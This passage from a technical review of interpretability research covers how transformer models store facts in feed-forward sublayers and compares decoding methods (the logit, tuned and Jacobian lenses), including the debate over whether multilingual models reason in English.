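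Other work also attributes factual recall to several components. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) find in *Summing Up The Facts* that several independent mechanisms each contribute to the right answer. Jia and colleagues describe research on "knowledge circuits", in which researchers remove connections between components to see how attention and feed-forward sublayers recall a fact together.

In 2023, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to explain the feed-forward part neuron by neuron. They chose 1,500 athletes whose sport Pythia 2.8B could name (baseball, basketball or American football). Attention in the first two layers combines the parts of the name, five feed-forward sublayers look up the sport, and later attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. When the team cut the model down to these steps, it still gave the right sport about 85% of the time. A classifier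 given only the combined name tokens was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that those five sublayers store many of the associations between athletes and sports.

The team's simplest hypothesis about the neurons was that each one recognises certain full names and adds everything the model knows about those people. One neuron can recognise a full name by computing

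$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1),$$

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The neuron is then active only when both words are there. Google DeepMind tested three consequences of this hypothesis, and all three failed:

- The five sublayers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them made the model worse.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team ablated neurons one at a time and compared the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
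- Neurons that write the sport should combine the two names themselves. To measure this, the team took a neuron's activation on the full name, subtracted its activations on names that share only the first or last part, and added its activation on unrelated names. The result is 0 for a neuron that merely adds the two parts and 1 for the neuron in the formula. In the median case, only 23% of the total effect of this kind came from the activation functions of the neurons that write the sport, so earlier sublayers had already done much of the combining.

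They also considered whether early sublayers turn each name into a distinct code, like a hash in computing, which later sublayers look up. If the model worked purely this way, the sport would be undetectable until the lookup began. Instead, a classifier identified the sport steadily more accurately from layer to layer.

One neuron did seem to have a readable role. It was more active on baseball players than on other athletes, and ablating it raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its input and output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.456, which suggests that it partly amplifies information already there. But it still picked out baseball players fairly well when the team removed the directions it shares with its output, so it probably does some of the lookup too. It was also active on "External" in "External Links".

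The team thinks it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. It found few neurons it could label, even though it knew which layers held the associations and which answers to look for. But the team studied only one kind of fact in one model, and a readable description may still exist.

### Why a model might spread facts out

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a feed-forward sublayer with $m$ neurons and hidden states of dimension $d$ can store a number of associations roughly proportional to $md$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number per neuron therefore grows with $d$, which is in the thousands in many models. When they trained small networks to store associations, the number of parameters required grew in line with the theorem.

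Such a store only has to make the right token score higher than the others, not return one clean value vector. The model can therefore tolerate much of the interference that Zhong and colleagues calculated for ReLU memories.

A store with identifiable cells is also possible. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one that uses three neurons for every pair of a subject and a possible answer and recalls every fact correctly. With 1,000 subjects and 100 possible answers, it needs 300,000 neurons. The paper notes that the store can be far more compact if the vectors for different tokens can overlap. The number of parameters then grows almost in proportion to the number of subjects times the number of relations. With 1,000 subjects and ten relations, that product is 10,000.

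These constructions show what weights can do, but trained weights may work differently. Still, a model that stores more facts than it has neurons can't store each fact in its own neuron. Nichani and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can solve an artificial recall task perfectly if either its attention or its feed-forward sublayer has enough parameters. The task therefore doesn't determine which of the two holds the facts.

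### Building a memory with readable keys

Instead of trying to decode an ordinary model, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, designed one whose feed-forward keys are easier to interpret. They object that the keys in ordinary models respond to hidden states that already mix information from many tokens, which makes it hard to pin down what each key detects. In their architecture, layer $\ell$ computes

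$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h_0).$$

Attention works as usual, but every feed-forward sublayer receives only $h_0$, the vector for the current token, after a normalisation step. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each sublayer has that many possible inputs. One can calculate every key's response to all of them without choosing a dataset.

When Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by the keys they activate, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. They can also compute all the feed-forward outputs in advance and store them outside the processor's memory, which reduces the computing resources needed to run the model. But for the model with 24 layers and 2,048 dimensions, a table of these outputs would hold about 6.3 billion numbers, roughly five times the model's parameter count.

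One experiment halved the feed-forward outputs to see what these memories contribute. On the tasks the paper classes as recall, accuracy fell by 70% on predicting a passage's last word and by 39% on easy science questions. On the four tests it classes as reasoning, accuracy fell by only 1% to 11%. This fits the idea that the sublayers mainly store information, but the comparison is uneven. On Winogrande, one of the reasoning tests, the full model scored 52% where guessing gives 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, is more informative because accuracy started at 70% and fell only to 68%.

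Making the keys readable worsens performance. With 737 million parameters in total, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 22.1 on web text, compared with 19.7 for an ordinary model of the same size and training. A hybrid version closes most of the gap by moving three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a module that takes the context as input. Ordinary feed-forward sublayers therefore seem to make good use of context.

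The athlete study gives an example of that use. In an ordinary model, attention has already combined "Michael" with "Jordan" by the time the middle feed-forward sublayers look up the sport. In MemoryLLM, these sublayers add the same vectors for "Jordan" whether the text is about the basketball player or the river, so anything specific to the player has to come through attention. MemoryLLM's keys are easier to read partly because they can't do this kind of lookup. An ordinary model's keys can do it, but no finite list of tokens covers the hidden states they might respond to, and any label for such a key generalises from a sample of texts.

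## Reading whole hidden states layer by layer

A feed-forward key responds to a whole hidden state, which can be read without working out what each neuron contributed. The logit lens projects the hidden state directly onto the vocabulary, while later methods first adjust it to account for the remaining layers. If projecting the whole hidden state at layer 10 through the output embedding gives misleading words, projecting a value vector that a neuron adds there probably will too.

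### The logit lens in different models

In the 48-layer GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the top guesses usually improved gradually. Early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses, the middle layers gave words of the right type, and the ranking was often close to the final one well before the last layer. The current token mostly disappeared from the top ranks after the first layer. But in one text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the lens ranked the second "plasma" first only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the word available until then in a form the lens didn't show.

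The lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, which would make the intermediate rankings meaningless. GPT-2 probably keeps roughly the same coordinates throughout because each layer only adds to the residual stream and training tends to keep weights small.

The lens works less well on some other models. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that it fails on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and that running the last layer before decoding only partly fixes this. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that even that version gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also found that in more than half the layers of OPT-125M and the multilingual model BLOOM, the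 top token was often the current token rather than a plausible next one.

Some newer models are easier to read. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models short stories about families that end with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In every model, the lens gave most of the probability to words for family relations from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The word wasn't always correct, or the same as the one the model went on to produce. For the longest stories, the lens was right up to 50% of the time in the intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but the model's output was right only 10% of the time and often began with a blank to fill in.

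### Bias towards some tokens

Even where the lens gives sensible words, it can favour some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the model's output and once for the lens. If $p(v)$ and $q_\ell(v)$ are these averages for token $v$ at layer $\ell$, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

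$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

This measure is zero if the lens predicts every token as often as the model does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, so the lens typically gave the tokens the model predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability. It is only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, although the second model is 75 times larger.

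Belrose and colleagues conclude that the changing guesses aren't like a rational person's beliefs responding to evidence, because such beliefs don't move in a direction that others can predict. A token may also appear near the top of a layer's list for almost any text, so interpreting a single list requires comparing it with the layer's average.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens treats the later layers as if they added nothing. In fact their outputs don't average to zero, and the coordinates that vary most differ from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues correct for both problems with the tuned lens, which has a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

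$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(hA_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector stands in for the average of what later layers add, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. (A matrix multiplication plus a constant is an affine map.) The model's own normalisation and output embedding stay as they are. Training then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_{\text{lens},\ell}\right)\right],$$

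the average divergence between the model's prediction and the lens's prediction at the same position. The target is the model's prediction rather than the actual next word, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model doesn't know. Training starts from the plain logit lens and takes 250 steps, less than an hour on eight GPUs.

The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also gave readable predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. So an affine map can recover much of the final prediction from earlier layers. But because the lens is trained to match that prediction, these results don't show that its words describe what the layer holds.

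### Testing which directions matter

A trained decoder might rely on something in the hidden state that correlates with the right answer but that the model never uses. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changes the tuned lens's output most. They removed a direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value. They then searched for the next most important direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They also removed each direction from the model's hidden states and measured how much the model's output changed.

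At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. In another experiment, on Pythia-160M, the ten most important directions were replaced with their values from a different text to test whether the lens's prediction and the model's changed in the same way. The changes agreed more in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

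This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses, but a decoder could pass both tests and still misdescribe the layer. In the earlier two-token example, the vector (2, 1) favours token A until a later layer turns it into (0, 3), which favours B. If the later layer did this on every input, the tuned lens would learn the same change and rank B first. Its output would respond to every intervention exactly as the model's does, even though the vector at the layer it reads favours A.

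### Reporting the answer early

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's output, so it may show the model's eventual output instead of what the layer holds. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) rejected it for this reason in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They wanted to know whether a model goes through English before producing a Chinese answer, and a decoder that had learned to predict the Chinese answer would hide any intermediate English. Curth and colleagues preferred the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each layer is to a state that the output embedding can decode.

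In the tuned lens's defence, Belrose and colleagues built it to follow how a prediction develops. If (2, 1) always leads to B, then a lens meant to show what the model is about to predict should return B. The lens is also limited in how far ahead it can skip, because an affine map can't reproduce everything that non-linear later layers do. Belrose and colleagues gave models a classification task preceded by wrongly labelled examples. In BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell to chance by the last. If the lens had simply been giving the final output early, its accuracy would have been at chance throughout.

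A lens can also be useful even if its words don't correctly describe the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model, by looking for unusual changes in the tuned lens's predictions from layer to layer. This worked perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But measuring how unusual the middle layer's hidden state was, without decoding it into words, worked at least as well on eight of the nine.

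The tuned lens brought no clear benefit over the logit lens for value vectors. Belrose and colleagues used both lenses to turn the weights of a small Pythia model into word lists and scored each list by how similar its words were to one another.

| Lens | Value vectors | Shuffled weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Tuned lens | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.010 |

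The tuned lens doubled the score for value vectors, but it did the same for meaningless vectors. It helped more with keys, where the difference rose from 0.018 to 0.030. Preliminary tests on larger models gave poor results with both lenses.

### Lenses for every component

A full matrix for every layer is expensive in a large model. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce the cost with OmniLens, which restricts the matrix to

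$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,PQ,$$

where $P$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $Q$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 64$, six of these maps together have about 19% as many parameters as one full matrix. To save memory, the training computes the divergence exactly only for the model's most probable tokens and estimates the rest from a sample. This let Pettyjohn and colleagues train 482 lenses for the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, covering the inputs and outputs of attention and feed-forward sublayers as well as the residual stream.

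On GPT-2 Small, the restricted lens predicted the model's output almost as well as the full lens, with an average divergence of 0.600, compared with 0.543 for the full lens. But the two lenses gave the same top token only 70% of the time on average, and 57% of the time in the first layer. Two decoders with the same training target and similar accuracy can therefore give different top words for the same hidden state, so a single word from either is weak evidence.

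Reading a feed-forward sublayer's output this way also differs from direct logit attribution. The lens estimates the final prediction from that output, which may not be what the sublayer contributes. For example, McGrath and colleagues found that a late sublayer can lower the score of whichever token is leading. Its output is then good evidence of which token is leading, so a trained lens could rank that token first even though the sublayer lowers its score.

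An experiment with toxic text shows a similar mismatch. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked six types of component by how many toxic words appeared when they read each through a lens, and again by how much the text's toxicity fell when they subtracted a toxic direction from each. Feed-forward outputs showed the least toxicity through the lens, but changing them reduced the text's toxicity most. Feed-forward inputs scored highly through the lens, but changing them made the text more toxic. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. With only six items, that could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that components with more visible toxicity are generally worse targets. But in this model, the component that showed the most toxic words would have been a poor one to change.

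### Features shared between tokens

Every lens so far gives its result as tokens, which can be a poor unit. "Bug" has the same column in the output embedding whether it means an insect or a software fault, while "London" and its Chinese equivalent have different columns. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, address this by training a sparse autoencoder on the columns themselves. It approximates the column $u_y$ of each token as

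$$u_y = \mu + \sum_i z_{y,i}\,d_i + r_y,$$

where $\mu$ is the average column, the $d_i$ are feature directions shared by the whole vocabulary, and $r_y$ is what the approximation misses. At most 256 of the weights $z_{y,i}$ are non-zero for any token in the main version. If a lens passes the vector $\tilde h$ to the output embedding, feature $i$ contributes $z_{y,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i)$ to the token's score. These contributions, plus the terms for $\mu$ and $r_y$, add up exactly to the score.

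For "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. The features that contribute most to this difference relate to software defects. Across 8,009 such differences in six models, the features alone gave the right sign and an error below 50% in 72% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. That was 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best simpler method. In Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per meaning also identified the sense of an ambiguous word in a text with 90% accuracy, compared with 96% for the whole vector and 41% for features picked using shuffled labels.

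The approximation's quality varies. When He and colleagues replaced the output embedding of Gemma-4-E2B with its approximation, the top token stayed the same only 33% of the time. The features also vary between training runs, so they are a convenient way to group tokens but may not be the units the model uses. They explain only why a lens gives a score, and that score may misread the layer.

### Whether multilingual models think in English

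A dispute about multilingual models centres on how much a lens can show about a model's reasoning. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 models prompts such as one to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. They chose prompts whose answers are a single token in both Chinese and English. With the logit lens, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. English makes up about 90% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the model translates into English, works out the answer there, and translates it back.

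Wendler and colleagues are more careful. They measured how closely a hidden state lines up with the columns of the output embedding, relative to how closely the columns line up with one another:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y}\,\cos^2(h,u_y)}{\mathrm{mean}_{y,y'}\,\cos^2(u_y,u_{y'})}.$$

In the 80-layer model, $E$ stayed around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the Chinese word replaced the English one. Most of the hidden state in the layers that look English therefore points in directions that have little effect on any token's score. The paper suggests that the model works with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

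In a small example of how this could happen, the three coordinates of a hidden state stand for the concept of a flower, the English language and the Chinese language. The column for "flower" is (2, 1, 0) and the column for its Chinese equivalent is (1, 0, 2). A hidden state of (1, 0, 0) contains only the concept, but it gives "flower" a score of 2 and the Chinese word a score of 1. If a later layer adds 1 to the Chinese coordinate, the scores become 2 and 3. The lens shows an English word followed by a Chinese one, although the English coordinate was zero throughout.

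Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for a stronger role for English. They had four models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it did for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, the most English-centred of the four. Nouns and verbs appeared in English more often than words such as "the". They then steered the models towards a topic while the models wrote in another language. Steering vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than those made from sentences in the output language.

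The steering result is stronger evidence than the word counts because it is causal, but it has another possible explanation. A model trained on far more English than other languages may represent concepts more precisely when processing English text, which would make the English vectors less noisy even if the concepts were not tied to any language.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) support the idea of shared concepts with patching experiments in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They ran Llama-2-7B on a prompt to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese, and replaced the hidden state at the last token with one from a prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian.

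| Layer of the replacement | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the replacement changed the language but not the concept, so the model can handle the two separately. Dumas and colleagues then averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts in five input languages, none of them English, and inserted the average at the word to be translated. This made the right answer more likely, whereas the average should have been a confusing mixture if each language had its own version of the concept. The same happened in six other models.

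This is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, but it doesn't rule out that the model works in English. If the model had converted all five words into the same English word internally, averaging five noisy copies of that word would also have helped.

A later experiment suggests that an English word in the lens can reflect another language's word order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes patching a hidden state from a translation into French into Llama 3 while it translated from English into German. In French, the adjective often follows the noun. Patching layer 14 made the English noun more prominent in the lens at the point where German would have an adjective, apparently because the patch had carried over the French word order. This result is for one language combination.

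Newer evidence also supports the English side. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) patched the last token's hidden state from translations that a model did well into ones it did badly. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching in a hidden state from a prompt asking for English started to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. This happened whether the hidden state came from the same sentence or an unrelated one, so it carried a general push towards English. The content of the sentence started to transfer at layer 17, and the choice of a particular non-English language only at layer 24. They found the same order in two other models.

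Those prompts asked for English, so it isn't surprising that their hidden states produced it. But English also takes effect about eight layers earlier than other languages, which suggests it is the model's default. In the toy example, this would mean the English coordinate isn't zero after all. Still, defaulting to English output is different from reasoning in English. The order also conflicts with the result from Llama-2-7B, where Italian took effect before the concept did. The difference might come from the models or from the tasks, since one study used single words and the other whole sentences.

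The answer also depends on the decoder. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three methods on the same hidden states. The logit lens produced the most English. The tuned lens produced more of the language the task required, as Wendler and colleagues would have expected. The third method, which ignores words and finds the language whose typical hidden states are closest, also produced less English than the logit lens. None of the three is neutral. The third, for example, has to assign every hidden state to a language, even if the state holds only a concept.

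If a decoder needs training, the text used to fit it also matters. He et al. fitted lenses on English or Chinese text and applied them to identical hidden states in two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Most of the lenses were Jacobian lenses, which use the average effect of the later layers instead of a trained prediction.

| Lenses compared | Prompts with different top tokens, across four layers |
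|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese text | 64% to 100% |
| Ministral, two samples of English text | 1% to 8% |
| Ministral, two samples of Chinese text | 2% to 10% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese text, with maps similar to the tuned lens | 24% to 94% |

He and colleagues fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted one gave the city's Chinese name. The same feature contributed most to both scores. Both lenses decoded the same concept, and the text used to fit each lens determined the language of the word.

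The plain logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this criticism doesn't apply directly to the results of Wendler and colleagues or Schut and colleagues. The English words they found do reflect something about the model, but it could be how the output embedding is arranged rather than the language the model computes in. A more direct test would be to remove whatever separates English from other languages in the middle layers, leave the concept in place, and see whether the model still gives the right Chinese word.

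## Accounting for later layers with the Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a hidden state as if the remaining layers did nothing, and the tuned lens is trained to predict their output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which they test mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. They calculate how a small change to a hidden state would change the final hidden state, average the result over many texts, and apply that average to the hidden state before the output embedding. The same calculation works for any vector in the residual stream, including a value vector.

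### An average derivative

A change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the later layers and alters the final hidden state at that position. Attention also carries it to later positions. The derivatives of every final coordinate with respect to every coordinate of the hidden state form a matrix called a Jacobian, which differs between texts and between pairs of positions. The lens uses the average

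$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

taken over positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and store the hidden states.
2. For each coordinate of the final hidden state, run one backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training. This gives the coordinate's derivatives with respect to the hidden states of every earlier layer.
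3. Average the derivatives over positions and then over prompts, which leaves one matrix per layer.
4. To read a hidden state $h$, multiply it by its layer's matrix, apply the final normalisation and the output embedding, and sort the tokens by score.

The score of token $y$ is

$$\frac{u_y\cdot (J_\ell h)}{\sigma(J_\ell h)}.$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the earlier two-token example, a later layer adds $Mv$ to the value vector $v = (2, 1)$. Any change to $v$ therefore reaches the output both directly and through $M$, so

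$$J = I + M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jv = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we ignore normalisation, the Jacobian lens gives token A a score of 0 and token B a score of 3, matching the total effects calculated earlier. The logit lens gives token A a score of 2 and token B a score of 1.

We can also apply the matrix to the tokens instead of the hidden state, because $u_y\cdot(J_\ell h)$ equals $(J_\ell^\top u_y)\cdot h$. This gives each token its own direction $J_\ell^\top u_y$ in the coordinates of layer $\ell$. In the example, the direction for B is (1, 1) and the direction for A is (0, 0), because the later layer erases everything that would have favoured A. With these directions, we can intervene on a word as well as read it.

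Including later positions improves the Jacobian lens. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model may retrieve "basketball" while processing "Jordan", long before it has reason to output the word. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, uses this example to explain why the Jacobian lens should work better than the logit lens. It notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens in the original tests.

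The review also explains why a derivative might work better than a fitted map. Later layers usually compute related concepts from a hidden state about basketball, and a map trained to predict the final state will include those concepts too. A very small change to the hidden state doesn't trigger that processing, so its effect should stay closer to what the state already contains.

### Whether it finds intermediate steps

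To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept to reach its answer. The sets cover two-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. Each concept is a single token that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted next word. A lens recovers the concept if it ranks that token in its top $k$ at any layer, and the overall score combines the results for many values of $k$.

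The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break. This fits the earlier objection that the tuned lens shows the answer early. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only fragments such as "vah" before 58%.

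A lens can find the right word even if the model doesn't use it, so Gurnee and colleagues also removed the concept's direction from the hidden state. On two-step facts, this changed the model's predictions about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, when the direction came from the Jacobian lens as when it came from either of the other methods.

In another test, they swapped two concepts by writing part of the hidden state as a weighted sum of two token directions, exchanging the two coefficients, and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Directions from the other two lenses worked substantially less often.

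Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to identify the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the "ant" direction simply contained some of the "6" direction, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. This is better evidence than most word lists have, because the intervention changes an answer that isn't on the list.

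One of the swaps bears on whether multilingual models think in English. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered "big" in Chinese, and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Exchanging the directions for those English words with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long", so the English directions have a causal role here. But according to the review, English and Chinese words for the same thing probably have similar directions, so the swap may have changed a concept that both languages share.

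### How much of the hidden state it covers

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from its readings alone whether these layers hold nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens fails to decode what they hold. The lens also reads only single tokens. A model that splits "twenty-two" into several tokens could still have one direction for the number, but the vocabulary would have no entry for it.

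The words also describe only a limited part of each hidden state. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, combining enough token directions can usually reproduce any hidden state exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only about 25 directions at a time, roughly the number active above chance level, and only with positive weights. These explained at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what random directions explained.

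That small part can still strongly affect the model's answer. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average for all concepts. They split each direction into a combination of token directions, which typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the token combination changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the token directions at their normal values, the success rate fell to 6%. So most of the remainder's effect came from later layers that turned it back into something the lens can read.

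A word can also appear in the lens when the model isn't using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks on eight passages, one of them in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in every task. Exchanging it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked for the passage's language or for a famous author who wrote in that language. For the author, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. As with a word from a value vector, one therefore has to intervene on a task to learn whether a word from the Jacobian lens matters for it.

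Conversely, when the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has information about line length in both cases, but the lens shows it only when the model is asked for a number.

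Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful. It needs no fitting, and in the later layers it reveals much of the same content as the Jacobian lens. Fitting the Jacobian lens takes only modest extra work, however, since it beat both other lenses with as few as ten prompts. Restricting the text used for the average brought no meaningful improvement.

### Replications

The review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The replication's lens used 25 prompts and left out the first four tokens of each, whose hidden states are unusually long. The researchers had to write new test prompts to suit the weaker model.

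| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual questions | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, though related words ranked well |
| Two-step facts | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The review counts the associations as a success because the test accepted only one word per prompt. For the two-step facts, it suggests that the questions were too easy. France and Paris may have such similar directions that the model can reach the answer without a separate step. Swapping "France" would then work partly by changing "Paris" directly, though the depth comparison in Claude is evidence against this explanation. The two failures could come from mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. The review still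 accepts the main claim that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. Its results support that claim for some tasks, but they don't show that the lens works equally well across models.

An informal test on GPT-2 gave more negative results. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did better in only one of 23 layers, where the two were practically tied. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't help, and neither did correcting for the tendency of common tokens to rank highly.

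This result agrees with the original paper, in which the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token prediction, and worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The Jacobian lens wasn't designed for that task. If it shows "spider" when the model predicts "8", it is marked wrong even though it found the intermediate concept. The GPT-2 test therefore doesn't show whether the lens can recover such concepts.

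The same test also looked at tokens one to five positions further on, and the Jacobian lens did worse again. This result is harder to explain, because the lens averages over later positions. But that average describes how a change to the hidden state would affect later words, and the words that actually follow depend on much else, including text the model hasn't yet read. The result is good evidence against using the lens to forecast text. It leaves open whether the lens has any advantage on small models like GPT-2, for which the plain logit lens already works unusually well.

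### When an average derivative is a good fit

Fitting a linear map to pairs of hidden and final states is a matter of correlation, while a derivative describes the effect of a change. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the two can nevertheless coincide. Treat the average of the final states from a position onwards as a function $f$ of the hidden state $h$ there. If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and $f$ is reasonably smooth, then

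$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit. The proof uses integration by parts to replace the derivative of $f$ with a term containing the gradient of the log density of $h$, which is linear in $h$ for a Gaussian.

A one-variable example shows why the distribution matters. Let $f(h) = h^3$, whose derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are unchanged and the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. This is because the line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), while the derivative measures how steep the curve is at each of those points.

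Yan and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-8B, both the error from the non-Gaussian distribution and the error that any linear map would make were larger in earlier layers. This suggests that the noise in the first third of the layers comes at least partly from the lens itself.

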